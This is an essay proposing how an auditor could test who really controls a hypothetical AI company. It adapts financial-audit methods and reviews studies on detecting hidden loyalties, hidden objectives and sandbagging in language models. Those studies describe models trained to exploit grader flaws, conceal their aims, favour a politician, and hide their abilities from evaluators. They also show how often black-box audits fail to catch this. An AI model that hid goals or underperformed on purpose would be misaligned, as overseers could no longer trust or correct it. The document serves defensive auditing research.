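An auditor with access to Larkfield's records and staff can start to find out who runs the company. No auditing standard covers how to do this at an AI company, so the steps below are a proposal. Most of them adapt financial auditors' tests of internal controls. A control can fail because it was badly designed or because people ignore it. The auditor checks the design by reading Larkfield's decision table for gaps, so the fieldwork concentrates on what people did.

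### Comparing the table with real decisions

The auditor needs a list of the major decisions Larkfield took during the year, and should not rely on the company's own register for it, because a sample drawn from the register will never include a decision that nobody registered. Most major decisions leave traces elsewhere, such as release dates, computing bills, payroll changes and edits to the model's behaviour rules. Suppose the computing records show that 14 projects went over the 5% threshold, but the register contains only 11 approvals. The auditor would start with the three projects that have no approval in the register.

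Next, the auditor takes a sample of perhaps 25 decisions and traces each one from the first proposal to the outcome. Financial auditors do something similar, called a walkthrough, when they follow one payment from the original order to the accounts. For each decision the auditor would ask:

- Who first suggested it, and when?
- Who saw it before the approval, and how long did they have?
- What changed between the first version and the last, and at whose request?
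- Who approved it?
- Did staff then do what the decision said?

According to the register, Larkfield's head of research proposed withholding a model on 12 March, and the founder, as chief executive, approved the decision on 14 March and told the directors the same day. But the company's messages show that the founder told the head of research on 3 March to write the proposal. Nobody broke a rule, yet the founder in effect both proposed and approved the decision. One such case is weak evidence, because chief executives are expected to suggest decisions. If 20 of the 25 decisions began this way, and none changed after other people saw them, the auditor would have good evidence that the founder's effective control is much wider than the table suggests.

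The last question on the list matters because a refusal may have no effect. If the safety committee turns down a request to run a model without guardrails, and the log records that use three weeks later, the committee has a formal veto but can't enforce it.

### Finding overrides and late approvals

Auditors can find overrides most easily by comparing times recorded in different systems. For example, the register may show that two managers approved a use of the strongest model on Tuesday, while the model's log shows that the use took place on Monday. The managers would then have approved the use after it happened, when refusing would have been awkward and pointless. Any company will have some late approvals because of emergencies and forgotten forms, so the auditor should count them by who ran the project. If Larkfield had 40 late approvals in a year and 31 were for projects run by the founder's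 closest colleague, forgetfulness would be unlikely to explain the pattern.

People can also avoid an approval requirement without overriding anyone. In Gujarat, many of the false pollution readings were just under the legal limit. At Larkfield, the auditor would look for projects that use 4.9% of the computing power, and for pairs of 3% projects with the same leader and purpose.

The auditor should also test the logs themselves by finding out who can edit, delete or disable them, and whether they have gaps.

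### Who can use the strongest models, and how much

To find out who can use Larkfield's strongest models, the auditor should start with the company's list of approved users and add everyone who could give themselves access. This usually means several administrators and anyone who can give them orders. The auditor can then ask an administrator to try granting access without a second approval, and watch the attempt. If the system allows it, the two-person rule depends on administrators choosing to follow it.

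Some of the users will be AI agents. Stix and colleagues point out that AI systems can have privileged access to a company's internal models, which may run with different safeguards from the public versions. If a log entry lists only an agent, the auditor has to trace the agent's instructions back to a person to find out who is using the model. The auditor would then count 50 agents that all take instructions from the founder as one user.

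How much computing power a person uses matters as much as what they have permission to do. Forethought worries about one person commanding a huge AI workforce. A count of log entries would miss that, because one entry might be a short question and another might start a job that runs thousands of copies of the model for a week. The auditor should instead rank people by the computing power their jobs consumed. It would be normal for a research director to top the list, but harder to explain if a finance chief or an investor's representative did.

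### Who can change a model alone

A person who can alter a model without anyone noticing has a different kind of power from a person who can use it. The auditor can list every point at which a change can enter:

- the training data
- the code that runs the training
- the instructions by which people or software grade the model's answers
- the written rules for its behaviour
- the finished model file
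- the standing instructions the model receives when it is in use

The auditor asks who could make a change take effect without a second person, then searches the history for changes with only one name on them. A second name does not always mean that someone else checked the change. A reviewer who approved a 4,000-line change in 40 seconds did not read it. Similarly, if one employee instructs both the AI agents that write code and the agents that review it, only one person has controlled the change.

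### People who objected or left

The records will usually name some people who objected, such as a director who voted no, a reviewer who rejected a change or an engineer who wrote a critical comment. The auditor should interview them, along with senior safety, security and research staff who have left in the past two years. The auditor can ask them when somebody last stopped something the founder wanted. If directors describe a recent case and engineers cannot think of one, the auditor should look into the discrepancy.

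The auditor should also find out what happened to the objectors afterwards, including their pay, projects and share of computing power, and compare them with similar colleagues who did not object. Suppose 5 of 12 objectors left within a year, against 1 of 12 comparable colleagues. The gap could be due to chance. If objecting had nothing to do with leaving, a split at least this unfavourable to the objectors would still occur about 8% of the time. Some people also leave because they lost an argument, without anyone having punished them. The auditor therefore has to use the interviews to establish why the objectors left.

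### Warning signs and innocent explanations

Nearly everything an auditor might find suspicious also happens at well-run companies, so each sign needs a follow-up check.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | What would help to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals dated after the event | An emergency, or a slow form | Whether they cluster around one person |
| Projects just under the computing threshold | Managers plan within their limits | Whether several share a leader or a purpose |
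| A gap in the usage log | A software fault or an upgrade | Who could turn the log off, and whether anyone reported a fault at the time |
| Heavy night-time use of the strongest model by one executive | A long automated job | The stated purpose, and whether any results exist |
| Two people who always approve each other's requests | A small team with few qualified reviewers | How long the reviews took and how often they changed anything |
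| Directors who get papers on the day of the vote | A fast-moving business | Whether routine papers are late too, or only contentious ones |
| Several objectors who have left | Better offers from rivals | What they say, and how many other colleagues left |

Fraud investigators have long relied on lists like this. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' biennial study of its members' cases, reports that 84% of the fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural red flag. But the investigators already knew who was guilty, and the figure leaves out honest colleagues who behaved the same way. Suppose one of Larkfield's 50 senior staff is abusing their position, and 30% of the honest ones show some red flag. About 15 honest people would have a flag, so at best about one flagged person in 16 would be guilty. A red flag alone is therefore weak grounds for accusing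 someone, though it does justify reading more records.

### How many records to read

Larkfield's staff used its strongest models 100,000 times last year, according to the log. Nobody can investigate that many uses in depth, so the auditor might take a random sample. The right sample size depends on how common violations are.

If a share p of the records are violations, the chance that a randomly chosen record is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n such records are all clean is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation needs that product to be no more than 5%. Solving for n gives:

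n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Share of records that are violations | Records needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Sampling works well for detecting sloppiness. If staff skip the second approval one time in twenty, an auditor who reads 59 records will probably find at least one case. By the same formula, if 299 records contain no violation, the auditor can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but that could still mean hundreds of violations in Larkfield's log.

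Deliberate abuse is likely to be much rarer. Suppose the founder ran a model without guardrails for private ends in 10 of the 100,000 uses. A sample of 299 records has only about a 3% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 26,000 records, roughly a quarter of the log. If there were only one improper use, the auditor would have to read 95,000.

Financial auditors partly solve this by sampling dollars instead of invoices, which makes large invoices more likely to be picked. Larkfield's auditor could sample chip-hours (one processor running for one hour). If the ten improper uses were big jobs that together took 2% of all chip-hours, a sample of 149 would have a 95% chance of including time from at least one of them. This does not help the auditor find a short conversation in which the founder asks how to get rid of a director, because it uses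 so little computing power.

Rules that flag exceptions work better than random sampling. A program can go through all 100,000 entries and pick out every use without guardrails, every use by a director or senior executive, and every approval that came late or from someone who reports to the user. If the program flags 600 entries, including eight of the ten improper ones, an auditor who reads all 600 will see those eight. An auditor who reads 600 random entries would have about a 6% chance of seeing even one of the ten.

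The rules can flag only uses that are in the log, so the auditor has to test whether the log is complete. If the chips that run the strongest model worked a million hours in a month and the logged uses account for 970,000, Larkfield has to explain the other 30,000. Most of those may have gone to crashed jobs and maintenance. The two improper uses that no rule flagged may look ordinary even in a complete log, and the auditor will probably hear of them only from someone who knows what the founder was doing. Random samples are therefore suited to measuring everyday compliance, while finding rare, deliberate acts takes complete logs, rules that flag exceptions, and informants.

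### Who exposes corporate fraud

Research on corporate fraud also suggests that informants matter more than auditors. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, including Enron and WorldCom. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first brought the alleged fraud to light. In 152 cases, it was someone other than the company's board or management.

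| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% |

Employees and industry regulators come across evidence in their normal work, whereas an outsider has to look for it. Incentives matter too. Under American law, a person who reports fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. In healthcare, where such rewards are more often available, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

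Employees and auditors often suffered for exposing fraud. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of auditors when someone else exposed the fraud.

In October 2002, a new American auditing standard gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud, and their share of fraud exposures rose from 6% to 24%. The Enron and WorldCom scandals had also frightened auditors, so the standard may not explain the whole increase. The increase still suggests that auditors who test who controls an AI company's decisions and models should have an explicit duty to look for deliberate evasion.

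The ACFE's figures are less favorable to external audits. In 2,402 cases that its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, and employees supplied 55% of the tips. Internal audit found 15%, management review 13% and external audit only 2%. External auditors look for errors big enough to mislead investors, and the typical case cost $104,000, so many of these frauds were outside the audit's purpose. The ACFE also found that frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months before detection, compared with 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees. One likely reason is that management can override controls, a difficulty that Larkfield's auditor also faces.

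Both sets of figures cover only detected frauds. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many go undetected. After Arthur Andersen collapsed, its former clients came under extra scrutiny, which exposed frauds that had started earlier. By comparing detection at these companies with detection at others, the paper estimates that only a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times, and that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in any given year.

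Someone might take control of an AI company without breaking any law, leaving money missing or giving short sellers anything to bet on, so several of the people who expose fraud would have little reason to get involved. Exposing a takeover would therefore depend on employees even more than exposing fraud does, at least while the company still has enough of them who can see what its leaders are doing.

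### Checking the records of a model's training

An auditor may also have to find out whether the company's models have a secret loyalty. Because the auditor cannot rely on a model to disclose one, the evidence has to come from the company's training records and from tests of the model's behavior.

The work on the records could go in this order:

1. Recompute the fingerprint of the model in use and compare it with the stored one, to be sure that the records belong to this model.
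2. List every training run that led to the model, with its data, its code and the person who started it. A stage without records is a finding in itself.
3. Compare the computing power that these runs should have needed with what the company actually used.
4. Have a separate AI model read the training data and rate each example for signs that it favours a particular person, then have people read the most suspicious ones.

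Auditors with access to a model's training data tend to find what others miss. Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in the software that graded its answers and not to reveal that it was doing so, then asked four teams to find this objective without being told what it was. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that the teams used behavioural tests, tools for examining the model's inner workings and analysis of the training data. Success relied heavily on samples of that data, and the team without them failed.

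The experiment was small, with four teams and one model, and the model's objective had nothing to do with serving a person. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) came closer to the danger that Forethought describes. Lamerton and Roger built what they call the first models with a narrow secret loyalty, which favoured one politician in certain conversations and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants.

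An AI monitor that read samples of the training data did fairly well at finding tainted examples. When an eighth of the data was tainted, five of the seven examples it rated most worrying were tainted. When about 3% was tainted, one of the top three was. These counts are tiny, but one tainted example is enough to start an investigation. The researchers warn that a more sophisticated attacker could disguise the data. An attacker who runs the company could also give the auditor a clean copy, though the fingerprints and computing records from the earlier steps would make that substitution harder.

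### Testing the model's behaviour

Questioning the same models worked much less well. Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of getting a model to reveal its loyalty through its answers. All five failed on every attempt when the auditor did not know who the model was loyal to, even if the auditor knew what kind of conversation triggered the behaviour. When the auditor knew the name, the highest success rate was 17%, and most methods did far worse.

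The second result is more encouraging for an audit of control than it sounds, because Larkfield's auditor already has a short list of people a model might serve, starting with the founder. A low success rate also matters less if the auditor can keep trying. By the sampling formula, a method that works 3% of the time needs 99 independent attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. The zero success rates are uncertain, because the researchers made only 30 attempts with each method on each model, and 30 failures are compatible with a true rate of almost 10%.

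An auditor can test a model for loyalty to the founder by changing only the names in its prompts. The auditor gives the model 1,000 business disputes involving the founder, then the same 1,000 with an unknown executive in the founder's place. If the model sides with the founder 62% of the time and with the stranger 50%, the difference is very unlikely to be chance. But the bias may come from a lot of flattering news about the founder in the training data, so the auditor should run the same test on another company's model. Lamerton and Roger found such comparisons useful because some of their unaltered models also gave loyal-looking answers to extreme requests.

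*AuditBench* tested audit methods on a larger scale. The researchers built 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to admit to it. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what it was hiding. At least one guess was right 35.5% of the time when the agent used only ordinary conversation, and 58% of the time when it also had the best extra tool, a helper model that wrote many varied openings for the questioned model to continue.

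Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this in ordinary conversation, but did much better with a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, because the model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 tries on some versions of the model. A similar test might expose a model loyal to Larkfield's founder.

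The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51% on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools for reading a model's inner workings helped with some of the easier models but on average made the agent slightly worse on those trained most strongly not to confess. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a current model might do considerably better, though it might also be better at hiding things from an auditor.

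### When the tests find nothing, or too much

Auditors can also mistake an honest model for a deceptive one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of auditors five models, two of them trained to hide their true abilities in certain tests. Forethought fears something similar, a model that works badly for everyone except the person it serves. After 160 hours, the auditors had classified one of the five correctly. They had missed one of the two deceptive models and wrongly flagged all three honest ones, which the opposing team had given odd but harmless habits as a distraction. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

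Extra training on a single correct worked example brought out the full abilities of every deceptive model. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was better at removing the problem than at proving it existed. Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models, including five from a practice round, and one team of auditors are too few for any statistical guarantee.

A clean result should therefore change an auditor's mind only a little. Suppose the auditor starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that Larkfield's model has a secret loyalty. If the tests catch 58% of real loyalties and never raise a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2%. If they catch only 22%, it lowers the chance to about 4%. The 5% figure is invented, and the detection rates come from models that researchers altered in a narrow way, which may make their loyalties easier to detect than a carefully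 built one in a frontier model.

To measure the auditors' detection rate, a separate team could plant harmless loyalties, for instance to an imaginary executive, in copies of Larkfield's model and mix these with untouched copies. If the auditors find six of the ten planted loyalties and flag none of the untouched copies, the audit report can give those numbers next to the result for the real model. The auditors should also keep some of their tests secret from the company.

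Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. An auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they think the top two levels are not yet feasible. They also want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true. A finding about secret loyalties would lapse as soon as Larkfield trained the model again.

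## Reporting to the board and the public

After testing, Larkfield's auditor has to report the results in a form that other people can act on. No standard exists for reporting on who controls an AI company, so the proposals below draw on accounting and on plans for AI safety audits.

### What the report should contain

Brundage and colleagues want AI audit reports to follow a standard structure that covers the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Charnock and colleagues would add the main uncertainties and any recommendations the company has not yet addressed. A report on control should also state which version of the audit criteria applied and include the auditor's list of refused requests. Transluce, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, has already promised in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to publish what access its staff requested,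 what OpenAI declined, and how that affected the conclusions.

American government auditors build each finding from a rule, what happened, the cause and the effect. With a few additions, a finding at Larkfield might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Rule | Nobody may use a model without its guardrails unless two people outside their reporting line approve in advance |
| What happened | The founder did so 14 times between March and August; six approvals came late and eight never came |
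| Cause | An administrator could grant access alone, and the founder asked that administrator directly |
| Effect | The founder could direct the strongest model with nobody able to refuse |
| Evidence | Usage log, history of permissions, interviews with two administrators |
| Confidence | High that these 14 uses took place; low that there were no others, because the log has an 11-day gap |
| Recommendation | Make the system demand a second approval; open since last year's audit |

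The confidence row needs two answers because the auditor can be sure of what the log contains and still know little about what it leaves out. The last row includes a date because a company can accept every recommendation and carry out none of them. Charnock and colleagues want the developer to publish its own follow-up report, listing the recommendations it intends to adopt and its plan for adopting them.

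### Four kinds of opinion

Financial auditors sum up their work in an opinion, which takes one of four standard forms. An audit of control could use the same forms.

| Opinion | In an audit of accounts | At Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The accounts are fair in every important respect | People followed the decision table, apart from trivial lapses |
| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for one specified problem | People followed the table, except that two projects passed the computing limit without approval |
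| Adverse | The accounts as a whole are misleading | The founder could take major decisions alone |
| Disclaimer | The auditor has too little evidence for any opinion | The company withheld the logs of its strongest models |

An auditor gives a qualified opinion if a problem is serious but confined to one area, and an adverse opinion if it is serious and widespread.

Under the stricter rule of section 404, one material weakness makes the opinion adverse. The founder of Larkfield holds 63.8% of the votes, a weakness that good conduct cannot cure, so the company would get an adverse opinion every year and readers would soon ignore it. The auditor could instead give separate opinions on the formal structure, on whether people followed the decision table, and on the use of the strongest models. Accountants already make a similar split when they examine data security at technology companies. In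 a SOC 2 report, they can assess either the design of the controls on one date or how the controls worked over several months.

Adverse opinions on the accounts of American listed companies are very rare, mainly because the Securities and Exchange Commission does not normally accept accounts that carry one. Companies therefore correct their accounts before the auditor signs. Nobody would reject Larkfield's report on control, so its founder would have less reason to fix problems before the auditor signs.

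METR has come close to a qualified opinion without using the term. In November 2026, it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's February risk report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, and METR also stated in its review of that report that it had not examined whether it was appropriate to omit the evidence. Without that statement, readers might have assumed that METR approved of the omission.

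### How much the auditor took on trust

Auditors can reach the same opinion after a month of independent testing or after reading documents that the company picked. Brundage and colleagues designed their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers the difference. They describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At this level, auditors rely a good deal on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. The two higher levels, which are not yet achievable, would require still less trust in the company.

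An audit of who controls a company needs at least AAL-2, because an auditor cannot determine that by examining any one system. Even at AAL-2, the auditor could not rule out that Larkfield's managers had forged the records.

Low assurance weakens a clean opinion more than it weakens an adverse finding. If an authentic log shows that the founder ran a model alone, that finding stands even if the auditor saw nothing else, but a clean opinion could be wrong because of records the auditor did not see. Accountants handle this through wording. After a full audit, they state that the accounts are fair, but after a cheaper examination called a review, they state only that nothing came to their attention to suggest otherwise. Larkfield's auditor should use the weaker wording for any clean result at AAL-2.

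### When the recipient is the subject

Most findings can go first to people below the board. Charnock and colleagues recommend that each developer make a senior safety employee formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the response. Serious or unresolved concerns would then go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

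OpenAI has agreed to a version of this escalation for Transluce's pilot. Transluce first raises disagreements about access or redactions with a contact person, and can then take them to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

The senior employee in charge of safety at Larkfield reports to the founder. This matters little if an audit finds sloppy paperwork in the research department, but a finding about the founder may never reach the board or the public. Two cases from the accounting scandals of the early 2000s show why it matters who hears a finding first.

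In August 2001 an Enron vice-president, Sherron Watkins, warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, that the company's accounting could destroy it. She advised him not to have Enron's usual law firm, Vinson & Elkins, investigate, because it had worked on some of the deals in question. Lay chose the firm anyway and agreed that it would not second-guess Arthur Andersen's accounting. The lawyers reported in October that no wider investigation was necessary, and Enron went bankrupt in December.

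In June 2002, WorldCom's finance chief, Scott Sullivan, asked Cynthia Cooper to postpone an internal audit that was close to uncovering his false entries. Cooper's department reported to Sullivan on most matters, but she bypassed him and went to the chairman of the board's audit committee and to KPMG, which had just replaced Andersen as external auditor. About two weeks later, WorldCom dismissed Sullivan and announced the fraud.

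Cooper could report to a committee whose members Sullivan had no power over. Larkfield's founder does have power over its committee members, so the auditor there has to compare several ways of reporting.

| Who receives the finding | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside directors, without the founder in the room | They know the company and can veto some decisions | The founder can replace them |
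| A trust or foundation that appoints directors | The founder cannot dismiss it | Larkfield has none; elsewhere, it may depend on executives for information |
| All shareholders | They can sell their shares or sue | The founder can outvote them |
| The public | Nobody can withdraw a published report | The company may have a right to redact it |
| A regulator | It may have power to act | It needs a legal basis to receive the report |

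The founder could also act quickly, dismissing the safety committee on the same afternoon it received the report. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, holders of enough votes can usually remove directors in writing, without a meeting, unless the charter forbids it.

The auditor could reduce that danger by first securing copies of the evidence, then sending the finding to all four outside directors at the same time. The founder could still remove those directors, so the auditor would also give a sealed copy to an outside arbitrator, with instructions to release it to every shareholder if any of the four lost their seat within 90 days.

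The founder should also see the finding before anyone publishes it, because auditors make mistakes. An approval may look late, for example, because a clock was set to the wrong time zone. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors without undue influence over the conclusions. At Larkfield, the founder could have ten working days to respond, and the auditor would print the response next to the finding.

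### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

The most instructive case of publication so far is METR's 5 November 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, noted that the public had previously learned about such speedups mainly from the companies themselves. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before and that AI accounted for most of the increase.

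Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR then published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

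Readers of the redacted report got its conclusion but only the weaker part of the argument for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears on whether the acceleration will continue. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them if they were necessary to get the report. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

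The published part was still useful. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was not false, but only someone who had read both versions could show how close it was to being false. An auditor of control could likewise compare what a company tells its board with what it tells everyone else.

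METR's rights had also improved. In its exercise with four companies in early 2026, METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It admitted that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected how hard it pushed back. It also admitted that it had sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

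Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that hiding evidence does more harm in AI than in established fields. Investors can accept an auditor's word about accounts they have never seen because accountants agree on how to check them. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and outsiders cannot help develop them without seeing the evidence. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

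The argument applies only partly to control. If Larkfield publishes its decision table, anyone can understand a statement that the founder broke the rule on guardrails 14 times, even without seeing the logs. A judgement that the directors are afraid of the founder is much closer to the opaque expert opinion that worries Cotra.

### Publication terms compared

The terms below are existing agreements for safety work, apart from GovAI's, which are a proposal by Charnock and colleagues.

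| Terms | What the company can remove | What the evaluator can disclose |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, November 2026 | Any non-public information | That redactions took place and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
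| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |
| GovAI's proposal | Sensitive information, narrowly defined | Whether any redaction is material to the conclusions |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain its working conditions and limits as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo's wording on unfavourable findings, which Mowshowitz quotes, is the clearest protection in any existing terms. However, OpenAI can still remove confidential evidence behind an unfavourable finding, and most evidence inside a company is confidential.

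Under Transluce's terms, its staff will have access to at least one internal-only model but cannot publish results about it. This is the restriction that would most damage an audit of control, because an audit of exclusive access has to cover the models that outsiders cannot use. An auditor could agree not to disclose what such a model can do, but would have to be free to report how many people use it and who approves their requests.

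The rules on talking to staff could also affect what the report includes. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. This arrangement may work for a question about training data, but an engineer with a complaint about the chief executive would probably stay silent.

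GovAI's proposal differs most in frequency, calling for detailed public reports at least every quarter. For Larkfield, a quarterly report could cover the use of the strongest models, exceptions to the rules, and changes in who holds which permissions. A yearly opinion could cover the share structure and the board's independence.

### Testing the reasons for redaction

Anthropic has given two main reasons for keeping information from the public. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training, as Anthropic explained in October 2026. Anthropic also argued that the details missing from the METR assessment could speed up other developers. This is more than an ordinary trade-secret claim, because anyone who wants AI development to slow down has a reason to want those details kept private, though keeping them private also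 protects Anthropic's lead.

A committee of the British House of Commons tested the argument by asking for the full report. Pip White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied under the same title that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material, but not a reason to keep it from a committee that would see it in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne's distinction is sound, although a company may reasonably doubt that politicians will keep the material confidential.

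These reasons are weaker when the finding is about governance. The table shows how they apply to sentences that might appear in a draft report on Larkfield.

| Draft sentence | Fair objection | What the auditor could publish |
|---|---|---|
| The founder ran the strongest model without guardrails 14 times | None; it contains no technical secret | The whole sentence |
| The founder's own project used 6% of the company's computing power, or 12,000 chips | Rivals could work out the company's total | The percentage alone |
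| One administrator can disable the usage log in the following way | An attacker could copy the method | That one person can disable it |
| An engineer on the training team said that nobody contradicts the founder | Colleagues could identify the engineer | How many people said so, without their teams |
| The founder overruled the directors on a planned takeover | The deal is not yet public | The whole sentence, once the deal is announced or dropped |

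In each case the conclusion stands and the company loses at most a detail. But the company's leaders have a stronger motive to cut these findings than technical ones, because chief executives rarely lose their jobs over a benchmark score.

The founder should therefore have no say over redactions in a report about the founder. Larkfield's outside directors could request redactions, giving a reason and an expiry date for each, and an arbitrator could settle disputes. The auditor would publish the number of redactions made for each reason. If 30 of 40 redactions were for "commercial sensitivity" in a report that contains almost no technical information, readers could suspect that the company was misusing that reason.

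### Resignation as a signal

An auditor whom the company overrules on everything can still leave. In accounting, the law makes sure that people notice. When the auditor of an American listed company resigns or is dismissed, the company must announce it within four business days under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, the form for reporting major events. It has to state:

- whether the auditor resigned, declined to continue or was dismissed
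- whether either of the auditor's last two yearly reports was qualified or adverse, or disclaimed an opinion
- whether the two sides had disagreements over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit that were serious enough to mention in an audit report
- whether the auditor had warned that it could no longer rely on what management told it

The company must also ask the auditor to state in a letter whether it agrees with this account, and publish the letter. The company does not have to explain why the relationship ended, so many of these notices report no disagreement and contain little information.

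In October 2024, Super Micro Computer, which makes servers for AI, disclosed that its auditor, EY, had resigned. EY wrote that it could no longer rely on statements from management or the audit committee. It had earlier questioned whether the board could act independently of the chief executive, Charles Liang, and cited COSO's principles on integrity and oversight. The share price fell by about a third on the day of the disclosure. A special board committee later reported finding no misconduct and said the facts did not support EY's conclusions.

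This is the nearest precedent for an auditor publicly objecting to one person's effective control of a company, and it offers evidence both for and against resigning. The market reacted immediately to a governance concern, even though no one had proved that any figure was false. But the public never saw enough evidence to judge whether EY or the committee was right, and by resigning, EY had given up its access to more.

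Under British law, an auditor who leaves a listed company must give the company a written statement explaining why. The company then has 14 days to send the statement to its shareholders or ask a court to block it. The court can block it if the auditor is using it to spread defamatory material needlessly. Unless the court does so, the auditor files a copy in the public register of companies. An auditor who resigns can also require the directors to call a shareholders' meeting to hear the explanation.

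AI evaluators have no such rules. In METR's exercise in early 2026, a company could withdraw before approving the use of its information, and readers would not have known it had taken part. Larkfield's contract could adopt the British rule and require both sides to publish their reasons within 14 days of the auditor's departure, with redactions only for security and witness privacy. An auditor can use this signal only once at each company, and a founder who wants the auditor gone may be willing to accept a week of bad publicity.

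## Reporting to regulators

If Larkfield's auditor publishes a finding about the founder, or resigns over one, readers can protest or sell their shares, but few can make the founder do anything, whereas a regulator sometimes can. In several countries, financial auditors already have to report certain discoveries to the state, whether or not the client agrees. No equivalent duty requires auditors to report findings about who controls an AI company.

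### Three duties in accounting

Congress added section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in December 1995. It obliges the auditor of a listed American company to follow up any sign of an illegal act, which the U.S. Code defines as an act or omission that violates any law or binding regulation. The auditor works out whether a violation is likely, informs management, and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows. The matter goes further only if three things are true:

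- the violation has a material effect on the accounts
- neither management nor the board has put it right
- the failure to do so would probably make the auditor resign or depart from a standard opinion

The auditor must then report to the full board, which has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

Article 12 of EU Regulation 537/2014, which has applied since June 2016, requires the auditor of a listed company, bank or insurer to report problems directly to the authorities, without first giving the company time to resolve them. A separate article on suspected fraud lets the company investigate before the auditor tells anyone outside it.

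Britain introduced its duty in 1994, after fraud brought down the Bank of Credit and Commerce International and an official inquiry recommended that bank auditors be required to report to the regulator. Rules from 2001 extend the duty to most regulated financial firms. If a reportable matter casts doubt on the integrity of a firm's directors, British auditing standards require the auditor to report it without telling them in advance, a rule that would suit an audit of control.

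| | Section 10A (US) | Article 12 (EU) | Financial firms (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
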